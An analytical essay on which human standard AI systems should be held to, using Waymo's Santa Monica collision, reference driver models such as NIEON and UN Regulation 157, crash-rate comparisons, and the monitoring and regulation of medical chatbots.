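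Trials, including the Oxford trial, are slow relative to how quickly models are replaced. A trial can still give lasting evidence about how people use chatbots, such as the fact that they leave out symptoms. But the error rates it measures apply only to the version tested, so a company that replaces the model needs new evidence that the replacement is at least as good. Repeating the cheaper tests on both versions can provide some of that evidence, but only if the trial has shown that scores on those tests predict how patients fare.

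### Monitoring after release

Some harms, such as poisoning from a salt substitute, are too rare for any trial to detect, or happen only when people use a chatbot in ways that nobody expected. For medicines, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator, which looks for patterns across thousands of reports.

Chatbots have no equivalent. In a *Nature Health* paper, Kaicheng Yang of Binghamton University and colleagues argue that harm from chatbots' advice is hidden from the doctors, researchers and regulators who might correct it. Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud* explains that the advice leaves no record outside the company's platform and people have nowhere to report it. The researchers' example is the man with bromide poisoning, whose doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT.

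Estimating how often a chatbot's medical advice harms people requires information from both the company that runs it and the hospitals that treat its users. The company could search its logs for dangerous replies, but many users will have ignored them, and the company rarely learns what happened to the users. A hospital knows what happened to its patients but not what the chatbot wrote. Even if it counted the patients who had followed bad advice, it wouldn't know how many other people had asked the same question and come to no harm.

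Yang and colleagues want companies to let users retrieve their health conversations and show them to a doctor, and to build ways to report and investigate harmful advice. According to Digital Trends, they also suggest making AI companies liable for malpractice, as doctors are. Yang doubts that companies will do enough voluntarily, because monitoring conflicts with their incentive to make money, and calls for independent monitoring.

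Access to old conversations would help in individual cases, but several chatbots already offer it, and a confused or embarrassed patient may not mention the chatbot. Reports would also be incomplete. Someone who stayed at home because a chatbot called their symptoms harmless may never connect the advice with what happened later. Omissions are especially hard to report because a patient may not know what the chatbot should have asked.

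A better source of rates would be a random sample of users who agree to a follow-up. An independent team could ask them a week or a month later what they did and how they are, and, with permission, check their answers against their medical records. Most people who ask about their health recover whatever they do, so the sample would have to be large or concentrate on conversations about worrying symptoms.

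Even this would miss people who never open a chatbot. In *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that AI also generates health claims and selects the information people see. Someone can pick up bad advice from an AI summary above their search results and have no conversation to show a doctor. Doctors could record some of these cases without waiting for the companies, by asking patients where they got their information and noting the answer.

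## Which human standard an AI should meet

Whether an AI's failure rate is acceptable depends partly on which of four main standards it is compared with. The first is the average person, and on the road that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The second is a careful and competent person, who pays attention and adapts to the circumstances but has no special talent. The third is an expert, such as a police-trained driver or a hospital consultant. The fourth is whatever the user would otherwise have done, such as taking an Uber, searching the web or putting up with the pain.

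An action can meet one standard but not another. According to the NTSB, four human drivers passed the stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street before the Waymo did. The Waymo therefore drove no worse than most of the drivers around it, but much worse than a careful driver would have.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with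 its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its "material safety benefit".

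Waymo didn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON is a reference driver model, a formal model of how a competent human would respond, used as a yardstick for an ADS. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how it works. Waymo simulates an emergency that another road user causes, once with its own software and once with the model driver. The model driver's response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road when the trouble began:

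response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so the model driver reacts faster to a car that swerves abruptly than to one that drifts. A lower intercept makes the model driver react sooner, and Waymo sets it lower for emergencies involving pedestrians and cyclists than for those involving vehicles. The simulation then tests braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the option with the best outcome.

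To pass, Waymo's software has to do at least as well as the NIEON model on both collisions and serious-injury events, within each group of similar scenarios. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at NIEON's level, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road and nobody can choose the best manoeuvre with hindsight.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied the NIEON model to 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The sample is small, but the software did better than NIEON on injury risk in every case.

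However, Scanlon and colleagues also point out that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the ADS under test. So the imaginary human in Santa Monica was already driving along 24th Street at 17 mph, the same speed as the Waymo.

### Slowing down before the child appears

Philip Koopman objects to this part of the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver adjusts to visible risks before anyone runs into the road, and that a child appearing between cars at school drop-off time is an ordinary event. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He also suggested that a careful driver might have taken another route, although this car had to leave the school somehow after dropping off its passenger.

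Waymo's own figures give a rough idea of how much a slower approach would have helped. When a car brakes steadily over a distance d with deceleration a, its speed falls from v to u according to:

v² − u² = 2ad

For the Waymo, v² − u² was 17² − 6², or 253 in mph squared, so a car that braked equally hard over the same distance could have stopped from √253, or about 16 mph. For the modelled human, it was 17² − 14², or 93, so the same driver could have stopped from just under 10 mph. The true figure for the human is somewhat higher, because a slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts.

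So if the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, the Waymo would have stopped in time at 15 mph, as would a human with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 10 mph. The speeds are rounded, and a slower car would have been elsewhere on the street when she ran out, but a small difference in speed matters as much here as a large difference in reflexes.

The comparison is even closer because the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. A car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds.

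In Waymo's defence, its car was driving 8 mph below the limit. Any lower speed looks right after a crash, and Koopman doesn't show how fast careful drivers pass that queue. Someone could measure speeds on 24th Street at drop-off time, but a panel would still have to decide which drivers were being careful.

The dispute dates back at least to 1899, when a car first killed an American. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recount how Henry Bliss stepped off a New York streetcar into the path of a car squeezing past a parked truck. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, but he was acquitted because the death was unintentional. Streetcar drivers already called the place "dangerous stretch", so one could argue that the car's driver should have slowed down before he saw anyone.

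Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* uses Santa Monica to compare several human standards, and the verdict does change with the choice:

| Standard | What that driver might have done | Verdict on the Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Driven at a similar speed, perhaps while distracted | Probably better |
| NIEON | Hit her at about 14 mph | Better |
| Careful and competent driver | Slowed for the queue and stopped in time | Worse, if careful drivers slow to about 10 mph |
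| Expert driver | Slowed earlier, or left by a quieter street | Probably worse |
| The passenger's alternative | Whatever a parent or an Uber driver would have done | Unknown |

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a model that could help settle the question, ReD (short for Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD keeps updating its predictions of what other road users will do and chooses actions that keep surprises small. Unlike NIEON, it can slow down to avoid entering a conflict. Waymo doesn't appear to have published what ReD would have done on 24th Street. The company also has an interest in the answer. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint behind ReD, discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the university received Waymo funding.

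Two federal investigations are open, and neither appears to have produced a finding. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March, is preliminary. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which is much closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect groups of children and how often they pass through school zones. Waymo replied, but its answers are blank in the public copy. Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

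### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have tried to define careful driving mathematically. UN Regulation 157 requires systems that keep a car in its lane on highways to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex contains two reference driver models, which help testers decide whether a human could have prevented a given crash.

The competent and careful driver model (CCDM) assumes that a car in the next lane is merely wandering until it is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the threat.

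Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded thousands of Americans' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the simulation and let each model respond instead.

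| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical timing | Later than the human in 27 of 34 cases | Earlier than the human in 28 of 38 cases |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In the other four cases, the CCDM never braked, and no crash followed. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

The CCDM brakes late because its delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is centred in a 3.5-metre lane, 0.85 metres from the line. If it moves across at half a metre per second, it will be about 0.1 metres over the line when the CCDM starts to brake, and at one metre per second it will be nearly 0.7 metres over. Human drivers respond to how fast the car is moving sideways, and 63% of those in the study braked while it was still entirely in its own lane.

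The FSM has the opposite fault of reacting to small movements that most drivers would ignore, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

The real drivers probably weren't unusually careful. Two thirds were under 35, although the researchers had left out cases involving distraction. An ADS that only had to match the CCDM could therefore crash where fairly ordinary drivers wouldn't, and testers might excuse the crash as unpreventable. Using the FSM, they could blame an ADS for a crash that no human would have avoided. Neither model would help with the Santa Monica case, because the regulation applies them only when another car cuts in, moves aside to reveal a slower vehicle, or brakes ahead.

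### Crash rates against average drivers

Crash statistics use a lower standard, the average driver, but they are based on real crashes. The latest peer-reviewed comparison seems to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers sorted Waymo's crashes into 11 types and divided each count by the miles driven. They calculated the human rates from police-reported crashes and states' estimates of the miles people drive.

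Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improvements in living standards, lists the study's main results: 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

These reductions are so large that Waymo probably beats careful drivers on these measures too. To match a 92% reduction, careful drivers would have to hit pedestrians less than a twelfth as often as the average driver. A stricter benchmark also seems to make little difference for insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

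The result depends more on where people drive and what counts as a crash. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. An ADS with a rate of 0.20 would have about half the average driver's rate in San Francisco but twice the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are 0.02 in San Francisco and 0.01 in Phoenix. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

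*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates. If one type falls by a smaller percentage than crashes overall, it makes up a larger share of the crashes that remain. The mix can show where an ADS is relatively weak even when the rate of every type has fallen.

None of this supports a conclusion about robotaxis in general. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that other operators release little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to.

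### Fewer crashes against repeated mistakes

Waymo's cars might injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but still pass school buses and enter construction zones. One argument is that the injuries prevented matter more. Waymo reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Over 100 million miles, that would be about 20 fewer crashes. The school-bus violations described earlier haven't hurt anyone, so on a simple count of harm the cars do much better than human drivers.

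The reply is that the cars share their software and so repeat the same mistake. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one at the same time. NHTSA (2026) lists the June recall over construction zones, which covered thousands of vehicles with one fault. A good record may reveal little about the risk of such faults. If one software release in 20 contained a serious fault, there would still be about a 60% chance that ten releases in a row had none (0.95¹⁰).

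An average can also hide a setting where the cars do badly. Koopman says the available data suggest that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, though he doesn't show the calculation. We can learn almost nothing about driverless freeway rides from the 56.7 million miles, because Waymo didn't offer those rides to the public until after the study appeared. Waymo's own testing method requires the software to match NIEON within each group of scenarios, rather than only on average.

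All-or-nothing comparisons also leave out the most practical option, which is to allow the cars only where they do well. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) describes California's November order, which took the cars off freeways but left them on city streets. Fewer crashes are a strong reason not to ban robotaxis altogether, but they do little to justify tolerating a known fault that the company could fix, or avoid by keeping its cars away from the places where it occurs.

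### What a chatbot replaces

What we compare an AI with matters even more in medicine, because people use chatbots in place of such different things. The Oxford trial is the fairest test of chatbots against web search. Its control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did and chose the right level of care about as often.

Good comparisons with telephone triage are harder to find. *ALLMTS* showed the value of the guidelines that telephone nurses use, but it compared two ways of using a model and did not test a chatbot against a nurse. A nurse can also hear that a caller is out of breath.

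How well AI compares with doctors depends on the task. In the NOHARM study, the best model scored higher on safety than doctors, but another doctor had already written up the cases. At the Boston clinic, AMIE's plans were about as safe as those of the patients' own doctors but less practical. Ordinary doctors aren't a perfect standard, since they often overlook a patient's circumstances.

NOHARM also provides a rough comparison with no care. Even the worst model risked severe harm less often than only reassuring every patient would have. But a doctor had thought these cases worth sending to a specialist. Most people who ask a chatbot about a cough would recover without any advice, so the benefit over doing nothing is probably much smaller for them.

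Whether a chatbot makes people better or worse off can depend on what they would otherwise have done. Suppose that 30% of people get too little care if they do nothing, 12% if they search the web, 10% if they use a chatbot and 2% if they see a doctor.

| What users would otherwise have done | Too little care without the chatbot | Too little care with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% nothing, 60% web search, 10% doctor | 16.4% | 10% |
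| 10% nothing, 30% web search, 60% doctor | 7.8% | 10% |

The chatbot is equally accurate in both rows, but it helps the first group overall and harms the second. Even in the first group, those who would have seen a doctor are worse off. A chatbot could therefore do good where doctors are scarce and harm where people can easily see one. Developers could estimate what share of users would have seen a doctor by asking them what they would have done without the chatbot, though people may not predict this well.

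### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these standards. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making the roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. This combination seems right, because the overall standard stops a country from rejecting cars that would save lives, and the careful driver standard lets investigators judge a particular crash.

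British courts already apply almost the same phrase to people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, given the circumstances they could be expected to know about. For example, a driver who had just dropped off a passenger at a school would be expected to know the school was there. Courts make this judgement case by case, without a formula for reaction times.

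Regulation 157 sets a similar standard for lane-keeping systems, but Olleja and colleagues found problems in its models. The newer international rules for automated driving apply more widely and combine testing with monitoring. American federal law has no general human benchmark. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can require a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk. But the agency is in effect holding the car to the standard of a careful driver by asking about "appropriate caution" in Santa Monica.

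British courts generally judge doctors by whether a responsible body of other doctors would support what they did. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors must also take reasonable care to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. This makes the patient's circumstances part of the legal standard. The law is unsettled on how far anything similar applies to a chatbot's developer.

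Regulators mostly decide whether a chatbot is a medical device based on its developer's intended use. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device, and the main exemption for decision-support software covers tools for health professionals, not patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation relies on the purpose stated in the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body before sale there. The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't set a standard of medical care. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to qualify as a device if its developer made no medical claims for it.

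OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, which affects its liability and also supports the company's position that ChatGPT isn't a medical device, although regulators can also consider how a company promotes its product. Even the output of Nolla's acne app has to match physicians' judgments closely before Utah will relax its oversight, while a general chatbot can discuss almost any drug or symptom without passing a comparable test first.
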